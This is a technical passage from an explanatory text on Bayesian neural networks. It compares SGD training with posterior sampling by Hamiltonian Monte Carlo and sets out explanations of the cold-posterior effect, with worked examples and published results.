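The choice of likelihood may matter more. For their main digit result, Mingard and colleagues used a squared-error posterior, which requires outputs close to +1 or −1 on every training image. The 0-1 posterior accepts any output with the right sign, however small. In a made-up example with three images, a random network's outputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.95 for two images of the same class and 0.9 for two images of different classes. We train on one + image and one − image and test on another + image. Under the 0-1 posterior, the test image has a 65 per cent chance of getting the right label. If the outputs on the training images must be exactly +1 and −1, the chance is 96 per cent.

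Both calculations use the same prior and images. Because the images are so similar, random networks usually give them nearly the same output. Most draws with the right signs separate the two training images only slightly, so small random differences often decide the test image's label. Outputs of +1 and −1 require a much larger separation, and the similar test image usually ends up on the correct side. The benefit depends on the size of the targets. With targets of +0.25 and −0.25, the probability would be 66 per cent, about the same as under the 0-1 posterior.

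This could also explain why networks trained with squared error resembled the squared-error posterior even though training stopped once the labels were right. Each step pulls all the outputs towards their targets, so the outputs for most images may already be close to +1 or −1 by the time the hardest image is classified correctly. This explanation is a conjecture. In the networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, the squared-error posterior was closer to the exact 0-1 posterior than expectation propagation was, so the choice of likelihood may matter less on some data.

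Mingard and colleagues used the 0-1 likelihood in their cross-entropy experiments, but the results don't settle the question. Before rescaling, their estimates for the digits added up to only about 28 per cent. Errors in expectation propagation may explain the shortfall. But the total would also be low if the 0-1 posterior put most of its probability on functions that training rarely finds, and the rescaling would have hidden this.

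A small experiment could separate the effects of width and likelihood. With 16 training images, one could draw outputs from the NNGP, keep the draws with the right signs, and compare their accuracy with samples from the squared-error posterior on the same images. If the kept draws scored near 83 per cent and the squared-error samples near 96, the likelihood would explain most of the gap that Peleg and Hein found. If both scored near 96, width would be the better explanation. If both scored near 83, neither would explain it, and the close agreement with 10,000 images would probably be due more to the amount of data.

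## Sampling the weight posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Guess and check samples a finite network's posterior exactly, but only for a few dozen images. The NNGP can handle thousands of images, but it describes infinitely wide networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids both limits but requires an enormous amount of computation. It samples a finite network's weights from the posterior under a graded likelihood, usually cross-entropy, which differs from the posterior under the 0-1 likelihood. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on standard image and text tasks and compared the results with trained networks of the same architecture.

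### One step of the sampler

HMC treats the weights θ as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape. The height of the landscape is the potential energy

U(θ) = −log p(S|θ) − log p(θ)

where p(S|θ) is the likelihood of the training set and p(θ) is the prior. Low ground is where the posterior density is high. One iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a random momentum m, with an independent standard Gaussian number for each weight.
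2. Simulate the particle's motion for a time τ in small steps of size Δ. Each step adjusts the momentum by half a step down the slope of U, moves the weights by Δm, and adjusts the momentum by another half step. The slope comes from the whole training set.
3. Compare the total energy H = U(θ) + |m|²/2 at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). Otherwise keep the old weights and count them as a sample again.

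A real particle conserves energy, so a perfect simulation would pass the test in step 3 every time. The test corrects for the error that finite steps introduce. If the energy rises by 0.5, for example, HMC accepts the move 61 per cent of the time. The test uses only a ratio of posterior densities, so the total P(S), which nobody can calculate for a large network, cancels out.

A weight that the data leave undetermined shows why this is efficient. If its prior is a Gaussian with standard deviation α, the particle swings back and forth as if on a spring:

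w(t) = w(0) cos(t/α) + α m sin(t/α)

At time τ = πα/2, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so the weight equals αm, a fresh draw from the prior, independent of its starting value. Langevin dynamics would need many small random steps to reach a weight as independent of its starting value. Izmailov and colleagues used this value of τ throughout, arguing that the prior sets the scale of most weights even after conditioning on the training data. Their samples supported this, since most weights varied about as much under the posterior as under the prior.

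### Exact only in the long run

If the weights are a true posterior sample before an iteration, they are still one afterwards, so given enough iterations HMC samples the posterior wherever it starts. Researchers use HMC as the reference because methods that need less computation lack this guarantee. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), for example, computes its slopes on random batches and skips the acceptance test. At a fixed step size, both shortcuts distort the distribution it samples, however long it runs.

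But HMC is exact in a weaker sense than guess and check, where every network we keep is an exact sample on its own. Early HMC samples depend on the starting point. *MCMC Can See Can't See* (2026) proves that no finite set of diagnostics can certify that samplers of this kind have converged, meaning that this dependence has gone. In one of its examples, four chains (independent runs of a sampler) ran on a simple distribution for 20,000 steps each and passed both diagnostics, although all four had missed the same peak.

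### Sixty million passes through the data

The main network was ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier with shortcut connections between layers. Izmailov and colleagues trained it on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10 and, separately, from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. A second network, with convolutional and recurrent layers, classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Izmailov and colleagues removed batch normalisation from the image network because it makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. They also left out data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering training images, because it does not correspond to a clear likelihood.

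The prior on each weight was a Gaussian with mean 0 and a variance of 1/5 for images or 1/40 for reviews. With a step size of Δ = 10^-5, one iteration on images took 70,248 steps, each requiring a gradient over the full training set. On CIFAR-10, three chains ran for 290 iterations each, and the first 50 of each were discarded, leaving 720 samples in all. The three chains took more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for an SGD network. Even on 512 of Google's TPU chips, one sample took about an hour. The other runs produced 120 samples for CIFAR-100 and 1,200 for the reviews.

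The tiny steps were necessary. In a test of 50 iterations without the acceptance rule, Izmailov and colleagues measured the log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the averaged prediction assigns to the correct label. It fell from −0.331 at the smallest step size (a typical probability of 0.72) to −0.895 with steps 50 times larger (a typical probability of 0.41).

### Did the chains converge?

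Izmailov and colleagues checked convergence with R-hat, which compares the variance of a quantity across all chains pooled with its average variance within each chain. R-hat is close to 1 if every chain explores the same distribution, and it rises if the chains are stuck in different places, because pooling them then increases the variance. Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for every weight and for every predicted probability on the test set.

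The predictions mixed well, with R-hat below 1.1 for about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on the reviews. R-hat was also acceptable for most weights, but it was very large for some, so the chains were sampling different distributions over weights. They may still have been sampling the same functions, because networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units make the same predictions. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same pattern in regression networks and attributes it partly to such symmetries. However, *The MCMC convergence graph* (2026) points out that R-hat can also be large because chains have settled in separate peaks with different functions or are moving too slowly.

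Good mixing in predictions is also weaker evidence than it may appear. R-hat compares chains on one probability at a time and does not measure which labels occur together, so two chains could pass this check without sampling any of the same functions.

On CIFAR-10, the averaged prediction from one HMC chain chose the same label as the average of the other two on 94.0 per cent of test images. The disagreement on the rest gives a sense of the remaining error in HMC, so we should not expect any other method to agree with HMC much more often than the chains agree with each other.

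### Averaged predictions

Izmailov and colleagues compared HMC with other methods by two measures. Agreement is the fraction of test images on which two methods give the highest probability to the same label. Total variation also takes confidence into account:

TV = average over test images of ½ Σ_y |p_HMC(y|x) − p_other(y|x)|

If HMC gives an image a 90 per cent chance of being a cat and a 10 per cent chance of being a dog, and another method gives 60 and 40 per cent, the methods agree on the label, but the total variation distance between their predictions is 0.3.

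The table shows the results for ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The deep ensemble averages the predictions of 50 networks trained separately from different random starts. Mean-field variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. Cyclical SGHMC is SGLD with momentum and a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. The last two columns use the test images with noise, blur and other corruptions added.

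| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
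| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |

HMC is 6.2 points more accurate than a single SGD network on ordinary images, but most of this lead comes from averaging. The deep ensemble, which averages only SGD networks, is already 5.1 points more accurate than a single one. HMC also had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-100 and the film reviews. For the reviews, a shorter run of 80 samples reached 86.6 per cent accuracy and a log-likelihood of −0.311, and replacing the Gaussian prior with either of two other shapes changed the accuracy by no more than 0.3 points.

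The deep ensemble is the most useful comparison for our question because it estimates the average prediction of the training distribution. Its distance from HMC puts a lower limit on how far that distribution is from the posterior. If two distributions over networks share 95 per cent of their probability, the shared part contributes equally to both average predictions, so the total variation between the averages is at most 0.05. A value of 0.115 would mean that at least 11.5 per cent of the probability lies on different functions, if both averages are exact and confidence counts as part of the function. Sampling error could account for much of the 0.115, since HMC's own chains differ by 0.074, but the true difference between the distributions could also be far larger than this lower limit.

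Izmailov and colleagues did not count how often each function appeared among their 720 samples. With ten labels and 10,000 test images, the samples would probably all have been different functions, so their results can't be used to estimate how often SGD finds each one. They conclude that deep ensembles approximate the posterior's predictions about as well as SGLD does, and better than mean-field variational inference. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, caution that a deep ensemble is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Sample-then-optimise for linear models is one such case.

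The priors also complicate the comparison, because Izmailov and colleagues tuned each method separately. On CIFAR-10, HMC used a prior variance of 1/5, while SGD used a weight decay of 10, which corresponds to a variance of 1/10. SGD's starting weights came from a different distribution from either prior. Some of the gap may therefore reflect different priors rather than SGD failing to sample from the posterior for a given prior.

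### One posterior draw against one trained network

Izmailov and colleagues report that individual HMC samples do worse than SGD solutions because they have a higher training loss. We should expect this from a posterior over many weights. Near a minimum where the total loss has curvature h, a posterior sample has variance 1/h, so it raises the total loss by an average of ½ × h × 1/h = ½ in each direction that the data determine. With 10,000 such directions, the increase is 5,000, or about 0.12 per image over 40,960 images. SGD moves toward the minimum and so avoids most of this increase.

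The sampled networks were also often confident and wrong. On some CIFAR-10 test images, samples from one chain alternated between giving the correct label a probability near 1 and near 0. The average prediction was reasonable because enough of the samples were right. But an argument about which single network training will produce concerns individual samples like these, whose errors are not averaged out.

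Izmailov and colleagues made the comparison most directly with a small fully connected network trained on MNIST digits. On clean test images, SGD, single HMC samples and HMC averages all performed about equally well. After they added strong random noise to the images, the SGD network was still right nearly 60 per cent of the time, and a single HMC sample only about 20 per cent. (Sampling at a much lower temperature closed the gap.)

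### Pixels that are black in every training image

A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), explains much of this fragility. Some pixels near the edge of MNIST images are black, with value zero, in every training example. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero in training, so it has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats weights independently, the posterior for that weight is therefore the same as its prior.

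In the two-weight unit, the second input acts as an unused pixel. Under squared error, as we saw, the posterior leaves w₂ at its Gaussian prior with variance 1, while training with a very small weight decay shrinks it to 0. Both methods output 1 on the training input, (1,0). Now suppose the unused pixel lights up, so that the test input is (1,3):

- The trained unit outputs 1 + 3 × 0 = 1.
- A posterior sample outputs 1 + 3w₂, which has mean 1 and standard deviation 3. It is negative, and so gives the wrong label, 37 per cent of the time.

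The methods agree perfectly wherever the training data have something to say about the output, and they differ where the data are silent.

Real networks have smaller weights but more of them. In the MNIST experiments, the prior standard deviation was 0.1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 to 100 unused pixels changes each hidden unit's input by a random amount with standard deviation √100 × 0.1 × 3 = 3, the same as in the example.

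Averaging over posterior samples would correct the output of the two-weight unit, because positive and negative values of w₂ cancel and the mean output is still 1. It doesn't correct the output of a network with hidden layers, because a rectified linear unit turns negative inputs into zero. If the unit's input has mean 1 and standard deviation 3, its average output is 1.76 instead of 1. The covariate-shift study proves that the same problem affects any direction in which the training inputs don't vary, as well as individual pixels. For convolutional networks, the relevant directions are those of small image patches.

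The study compared HMC with SGD using a weight decay that matched HMC's Gaussian prior. Both methods therefore used the same posterior density, but SGD searched for its peak while HMC sampled from the whole distribution. For the fully connected network, accuracy on clean digits was 98.5 per cent for SGD and 98.2 per cent for HMC's averaged predictions. With Gaussian noise, SGD scored 70.6 per cent and HMC 43.2 per cent. On brightened images, SGD scored 50.6 per cent and HMC 22.3 per cent. HMC was slightly more accurate than SGD on images with added stripes.

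Two further experiments support the explanation. Noise confined to the 50 directions in which the training images vary least hurt HMC badly but barely affected SGD, while noise in the 50 most variable directions affected both about equally. Izmailov and colleagues also gave the first layer a prior with little variance in the directions that the data do not constrain. For a convolutional network on noisy digits, this raised HMC's accuracy from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent. The prior helped little on brightened or foggy images, where the main problem is that a constant shift in brightness is multiplied by the sum of each filter's weights.

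This gap in robustness between SGD and HMC comes mainly from weight decay and the scale of the prior, not from gradient descent itself avoiding fragile solutions. Without weight decay, an unused weight keeps its random starting value, as w₂ did in the two-weight unit. If the prior is the initialisation distribution, as in our definition of P_B, training and the posterior then give the unused weights exactly the same distribution. SGD without weight decay was still fairly robust in the study, but only because standard initialisation makes the weights small. When the researchers started from larger weights, robustness fell on most kinds of corruption.

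The same mechanism can lower HMC's accuracy on ordinary test images when the training set is very small, because a few examples leave many directions unconstrained. With 50 MNIST digits, SGD's accuracy was 66.4 per cent and HMC's was 53.4 per cent. With 100 digits, SGD reached 74.3 per cent and HMC 65.4 per cent, and with 1,000 both reached about 90 per cent.

Posterior samples are sometimes more robust than SGD-trained networks. The study also trained networks on digits in which ten added pixels revealed the correct label, then removed this clue at test time. A single SGD-trained convolutional network scored 48.6 per cent, HMC 64.3 and a deep ensemble 73.0. A network can fit such training data by using the clue, the digit or both, and the SGD-trained network relied on the clue enough to lose half its accuracy. The ensemble's score suggests that much of HMC's advantage over the single network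 comes from averaging the predictions of many networks.

### Samplers that start from trained networks

Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling now costs about as much as ordinary training, once each chain has a good starting point. They collect results in which recent samplers match or beat trained networks:

- For an 11-million-weight image classifier on CIFAR-10, sampling reached 91 per cent accuracy, against 90 for a deep ensemble. Its log-likelihood was also better, at −0.26 against −0.30.
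- For a 22-million-weight vision transformer, accuracy was equal at 77 per cent, and the log-likelihood improved from −0.99 to −0.77.
- For a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama 3, with 218 million of its 8 billion weights sampled, the sampler was better than SGD at detecting unfamiliar text but had a higher loss on English, 4.40 against 4.20.

These results are good for prediction, but they provide little evidence about whether SGD samples the posterior. *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (2026) describes the now common method, which is to train several networks and then run a separate chain from each. Suppose region A has 90 per cent of the posterior probability and region B has 10 per cent, but training enters each half the time. If the chains never cross between regions, half the samples will come from A and half from B. The sampler corrects the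 distribution within each region, but the split between regions still comes from SGD, and that split is what we want to test. Izmailov and colleagues' chains are more informative on this question because they did not start from trained networks.

Some evidence suggests that such chains stay close to where they begin. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) started two samplers from the members of deep ensembles on 30 classification datasets. One improved the ensemble's predictive score by less than half a per cent on average. An extensive search found no settings that let the other move without making its predictions worse. Either the ensembles already predicted much as the posterior would, or the chains failed to reach the parts of the posterior that would have changed the predictions.

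Batch gradients introduce a further error. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) studies a sampler that moves at constant speed and uses the noise in batch gradients for its randomness. The paper proves that the sampler targets the posterior if the noise is equal in all directions, and that unequal noise shifts it to a different distribution. On a ten-dimensional test problem with a known answer, the measured bias rose from 0.003 with equal noise to 0.502 with correlated noise. Rescaling the gradients to even out the noise, which ordinary SGD does not do, reduced the bias to 0.055. Sommer and Rügamer nevertheless consider errors from finite step sizes less important in practice than poor starting points and too few samples, and they advise against insisting on the acceptance test in large networks.

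The prior can matter more than the sampler. Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared SGLD with a version that adapts its step size. They did not compare either with SGD. On MNIST, adapting the step size changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Replacing the Gaussian prior with one that favours many near-zero weights raised accuracy by almost three points, to about 98 per cent.

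Convincing evidence of convergence still comes from small networks. In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026) ran four chains from four different trained networks on a house-price dataset. With 752 weights, nearly all their samplers converged. With 5,852 weights, a self-tuning form of HMC still converged, one of the newer samplers mixed slowly, and another stayed close to whichever trained network it started from. Test error settled well before the chains mixed, so accurate predictions don't show that a sampler has converged.

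Arnstad and colleagues found the same unused-pixel effect on MNIST, where they did not expect convergence. Their samplers came within 0.8 points of SGD's accuracy on clean digits, but the weights on unused pixels still followed the prior, and noise hurt the sampled fully connected network more than the SGD network. Arnstad and colleagues also tried a prior that gives each weight a substantial chance of being exactly zero. With this prior, only 5 per cent of the weights on unused pixels were non-zero, and the sampled networks became clearly more robust to noise, though still less robust than the SGD network.

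## Why colder posteriors often predict better

So far, we have compared training only with posteriors at temperature T = 1, the value that Bayes' rule implies. Yet Bayesian networks often predict better when researchers lower T, which sharpens the posterior around its peaks. This is called the cold-posterior effect. SGD also beat the T = 1 posterior in some experiments. Whether this means that SGD samples from a colder posterior depends on what causes the effect and on which likelihood the posterior uses.

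### Cooling and tempering

A cold posterior raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T, with T below 1:

p_T(θ|S) ∝ [p(S|θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

A setting of the weights that has twice the density of another at T = 1 has 2^10 = 1,024 times the density at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, all the probability gathers at the highest peak, where gradient descent with weight decay would end if it found the global minimum.

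Some studies instead temper only the likelihood, using p(S|θ)^(1/T) p(θ), which counts each training example 1/T times. Cooling the whole posterior does the same and also sharpens the prior. If the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², cooling reduces its variance to Tσ².

The two-weight unit shows the difference. Suppose the target for the input (1,0) is 1, the likelihood has noise variance 1, and both weights have prior variance 1.

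| Posterior | Mean of w₁ | Variance of w₁ | Variance of w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Cold, T = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Tempered likelihood, T = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Cooling doesn't change the mean, but it makes both weights less variable, even w₂, which the data don't determine. Tempering moves w₁ towards its target and has no effect on w₂. Undetermined weights made HMC samples fragile on noisy images, so cooling can help there by making those weights less variable, which tempering can't do.

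### The 2020 experiments

Wenzel and colleagues identified the effect in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* with two networks. One was a ResNet-20 trained on randomly flipped and shifted copies of 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The other was a convolutional and recurrent network trained on 20,000 film reviews. Each weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1. They sampled with a form of Langevin dynamics that uses momentum and random batches but has no acceptance test. To limit the resulting errors, they adjusted the dynamics to each layer and repeatedly lowered the step size to zero, saving a network only at the end of each cycle. For the photographs, they averaged the predictions of 27 networks.

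At T = 1 this average classified 88.2 per cent of test photographs correctly, while a single SGD network scored 92.2 per cent. Accuracy was much better at temperatures below about 0.1 and stayed high down to T = 10^-4, where the average beat the SGD network. On the reviews, accuracy was 82.0 per cent at T = 1 and highest at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

The comparison with SGD was slightly uneven. Wenzel and colleagues tuned the SGD image network separately, so its weight decay did not match the prior. On the reviews, they reported the highest test accuracy SGD reached at the end of any pass through the data, which makes SGD look better. Neither choice affects the comparison between temperatures, where only T changed. They also found four earlier papers that had sampled networks at low temperatures, two of them initially by accident. They knew of no published Bayesian network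 that performed well at T = 1.

### Was the sampler at fault?

If the sampler were inaccurate at T = 1, the effect would reveal nothing about the posterior itself. Wenzel and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- Under exact Langevin dynamics, the momenta have a known distribution. For the image network, 2 of 132 groups of weights fell outside the range that should contain 99 per cent of them, about as many as expected.
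- If the data come from a network drawn from the prior, T = 1 must give the best predictions on average. In small networks trained on 100 such examples, both their sampler and HMC did best at T = 1.
- Changing the batch size from 32 to 256 on the photographs changed the strength of the noise, but the best temperature was always below 1.
- They extrapolated to an average over infinitely many samples, which still predicted worse at T = 1 than at low temperatures.

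The first test is weaker than it looks, because the momenta can have the right distribution while the weights stay near one minimum. The second is more convincing but covers only tiny networks.

Izmailov and colleagues did not find the effect on the reviews when they sampled the same architecture with HMC. Of the six temperatures they tried, from 0.03 to 10, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood. When they ran the 2020 code with its default settings, accuracy at T = 1 was 85.5 per cent, well above the published figure. The effect on the reviews therefore probably came from the sampler or its settings. But the same code did reproduce the effect on the photographs, so that result needs another explanation.

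### Randomly altered training images

Izmailov and colleagues traced the effect on photographs to data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts the training images. They ran the 2020 sampler with and without augmentation, using either batch normalisation or a replacement that normalises each image separately.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
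| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Separate | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Separate | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling raised accuracy by about four points with augmentation, but without augmentation it lowered accuracy by two to three points, regardless of the normalisation used. In a similar test without augmentation or batch normalisation, Wenzel and colleagues had found a best accuracy of 87.8 per cent at T = 0.019, compared with 87.1 at T = 1. The test loss was about the same at both temperatures, so any remaining effect was small.

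Augmentation could cause the effect if the likelihood gives the augmented data too little weight. The usual method averages the log-likelihood over the altered copies of an image, so together they count as one example. If the copies were worth five independent images, the log-likelihood should be five times as large, which corresponds to T = 1/5. Heek and Kalchbrenner had used that temperature with roughly this justification. Wenzel and colleagues disagreed because they interpreted augmentation as an approximation to a model that averages its predictions over the altered copies, and in that model the number of examples stays the same.

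Nabarro and colleagues (2022) tested a likelihood that incorporates data augmentation properly, and the cold posterior effect persisted, as Zhang (2024) reports in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*. The table shows that augmentation can determine whether the effect appears, but Nabarro and colleagues' result suggests that handling augmentation informally in the likelihood does not fully explain it.

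### Labels that are cleaner than the model assumes

The likelihood can also understate the evidence if the labels are more reliable than the model assumes. Suppose three people independently label each image, each choosing label y with probability p(y|x,θ). If a dataset keeps only the images on which all three agree, the probability that it keeps an image with label y is p(y|x,θ)³. The correct likelihood is then the cube of the usual one, which is the same as tempering at T = 1/3. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) attributes the advantage of colder posteriors to this general kind of data curation.

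Curation gives a meaning to a construction that Wenzel and colleagues had rejected. They noted that the powers p(y|x,θ)^(1/T) add up to less than 1 over the labels, so a proper likelihood needs an extra outcome to take the remaining probability. They objected that it is not Bayesian to give probability to an outcome that cannot happen. In a curated dataset, the extra outcome is that the labellers disagree, which does happen, but the dataset leaves out the images they disagree on.

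Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) connected cold posteriors with aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the labels. In regression, for example, if the model assumes Gaussian noise with variance 1 but the true variance is 0.1, tempering the likelihood at T = 0.1 makes it proportional to the correct one. Zhang reports that better likelihoods, such as the one Kapoor and colleagues (2022) proposed, reduced the cold posterior effect.

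SGD can work well even when the likelihood gives the data too little weight, because researchers tune the weight decay. Dividing the weight decay by ten moves the minimum of the training cost exactly as much as multiplying the log-likelihood by ten. A posterior at T = 1 would still be too spread out. SGD's success is therefore only weak support for Wenzel and colleagues' view that the likelihood is unlikely to explain why colder posteriors predict better.

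### Poor priors

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior, more than the likelihood, was why colder posteriors predicted better. When they drew random ResNet-20 networks from the prior, each network gave high probability to the same few classes for almost every photograph. This suggests a bad prior but isn't conclusive, because training examples from other classes quickly rule out such functions, and the posterior depends on the relative probabilities of the functions that remain. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the advantage of colder posteriors, nor did scaling the variance by layer as standard initialisation does.

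They also found that the best temperature fell as networks became deeper or wider. The extra training loss of posterior samples may explain this. As we saw, this loss averages ½ at T = 1 for each direction that the data determine. At temperature T it averages T/2, so cooling to T = 0.1 removes nine-tenths of it. If larger networks have more of these directions, cooling reduces their training loss by more.

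Changing the shape of the prior has had mixed results. According to *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026), Fortuin and colleagues (2022) found that heavier-tailed priors, which allow more very large weights, improved predictions and reduced the cold posterior effect when they sampled with batch gradients. In the 2026 paper's own tests with variational inference, the choice of prior made little difference.

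### Underfitting and the choice of temperature

Zhang argues that a bad prior or likelihood causes the effect only if it makes the posterior underfit. The argument uses tempered likelihoods and starts from how the average training loss changes with λ = 1/T:

d/dλ (average total training loss) = −(variance of the total training loss)

The average and the variance are over networks drawn from the tempered posterior. A variance cannot be negative, so cooling never raises the average training loss. For example, suppose half the posterior is on networks with a total loss of 10 and half on networks with 12. The average is 11 and the variance is 1. Raising λ from 1 to 1.1 shifts some weight to the lower-loss networks and lowers the average to about 10.9.

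If cooling the posterior improves test predictions as well as the fit to the training data, then some distribution does better than the Bayesian posterior on both. Zhang defines this as underfitting, so the cold posterior effect implies underfitting almost by definition. This rules out overfitting as an explanation, but it doesn't identify what caused the underfitting. In Zhang's experiments, data augmentation strengthened both the underfitting and the effect.

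Zhang also shows that a tempered posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different model. For each training input x, let Z(x,θ) be the sum of p(y|x,θ)^(1/T) over the possible labels. We can then rewrite that example's contribution as

p(y|x,θ)^(1/T) = [p(y|x,θ)^(1/T) / Z(x,θ)] × Z(x,θ)

The part in square brackets is a proper likelihood with sharper predictions. The remaining factor, Z, depends on the weights but not on the label, so we can move it into the prior. With two labels and T = 0.1, Z is 0.90 if the network gives one label a probability of 0.99, but only 0.002 if it gives each label 0.5. The new prior therefore gives much more weight to networks that are confident on the training inputs, whichever labels they predict.

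Lowering T thus amounts to assuming that the inputs have clear labels, which is often reasonable for curated photographs. This makes temperature a modelling choice, like the noise level in a regression. With a graded likelihood, there is no special reason to treat the posterior at T = 1 as "the" posterior of a network, because it is only as good as the prior and likelihood that define it.

### Errors from approximate posteriors

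Even when the model is exactly right, cooling can improve predictions by correcting an error in the approximation to the posterior. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves this for mean-field variational inference in linear regression. For test inputs that resemble the training data, the method's predictions are on average at least as uncertain as those of the exact posterior, although researchers usually expect it to be overconfident.

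Correlations between the weights explain why. Suppose a linear model has two weights with prior variance 1, and both inputs are equal in every training example. The data then constrain only the sum of the weights. Under the exact posterior, one weight can be large if the other is small, but the method's independent Gaussians cannot represent this correlation. They give each weight too little variance but the sum too much.

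The error can become very large in high dimensions. Suppose the data reduce the exact variance from 1 to 0.01 in the direction where all the inputs are equal, and leave it at 1 in every other direction. The formula that Odgers and colleagues use gives an approximate variance in that direction of 0.02 with two weights and 0.91 with 1,024 weights, so in the larger case the data have barely reduced it. Cooling multiplies the approximate variance by T, so with 1,024 weights, T = 0.011 restores the correct value in that direction.

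The best temperature also depends on the test inputs. On real regression datasets, Odgers and colleagues found that temperatures below 1 brought the approximation closest to the exact posterior for inputs like the training data, while temperatures above 1 were often best for unfamiliar inputs. In these experiments, the cold approximation predicts well because it is closer to the exact posterior at T = 1, so its accuracy is not evidence for a colder exact posterior.

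Cheng and colleagues compared how much the prior and the approximation method each matter. Without data augmentation, they trained convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They combined seven approximation methods with up to four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) and varied the temperature T from 1 to 10^-7. For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the different priors largely overlapped.

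The choice of method mattered much more. The two variational methods showed a strong effect. So did a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one trained network, though its results varied more between measures. Methods that train a group of networks and push them apart were less sensitive to temperature and often matched or beat SGD. Performance barely changed with temperature when these methods pushed the networks' weights apart, and it was slightly better at low temperatures when they pushed the predictions apart.

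These results show that the effect can occur without augmentation, but not whether it would occur under exact sampling. Cheng and colleagues also kept each prior's settings fixed, so they compared a few simple shapes rather than the best prior of each kind. Their findings are compatible with Fortuin and colleagues' result, because a crude approximation may hide differences between priors that a better sampler would reveal.

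### A test in reinforcement learning

*Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) found the effect in Q-learning, where a network learns to predict the total future reward of each action. A Bayesian agent uses its uncertainty about these predictions to decide when to explore. Cooling makes the agent underestimate that uncertainty, so one might expect it to explore too little and perform worse.

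Lower temperatures nevertheless gave better scores on a set of simplified Atari games, with 50 runs at each setting. They helped even on Breakout, the game on which van der Vaart and colleagues had tuned the algorithm at T = 1. On Deep Sea, a task designed to require exploration, a group of networks trained at T = 0 also beat the posterior. None of these experiments used data augmentation, so augmentation cannot explain the results.

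Both the likelihood and the prior had problems. The likelihood was Gaussian, but the measured prediction errors fitted neither a Gaussian nor a logistic distribution. The trained weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian and were closer to a Laplace distribution, and a Laplace prior improved performance. This improvement is stronger evidence for the Laplace prior than the match with the trained weights, because the weights also reflect the optimiser and the data.

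### With a 0-1 likelihood, cooling can change nothing

All of these studies used graded likelihoods. Guess and check uses the 0-1 likelihood, and there cooling can have no effect at all on the functions. Consider a classifier with L layers, rectified linear units and no biases, whose weights have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance σ². Multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies all the outputs by c^L, which changes no labels, so M(cθ) = M(θ). Cooling to temperature T then works as follows:

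1. The likelihood is either 0 or 1, and raising it to the power 1/T leaves it unchanged.
2. The prior density is proportional to exp(−|θ|²/(2σ²)). Raised to the power 1/T, it becomes exp(−|θ|²/(2Tσ²)), a Gaussian with variance Tσ².
3. A draw from this narrower Gaussian has the same distribution as √T times a draw from the original. Multiplying the weights by √T changes no labels, so the same draws fit the training set and they compute the same functions as before.

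The function posterior is therefore the same at every positive temperature:

P_B,T(f|S) = P_B(f|S)

In the two-weight unit, the function depends only on the angle of the point (w₁, w₂). Cooling moves all the points towards the origin without changing their angles, so the three functions keep their probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The result also holds if the layers have different prior variances, since cooling multiplies every variance by T.

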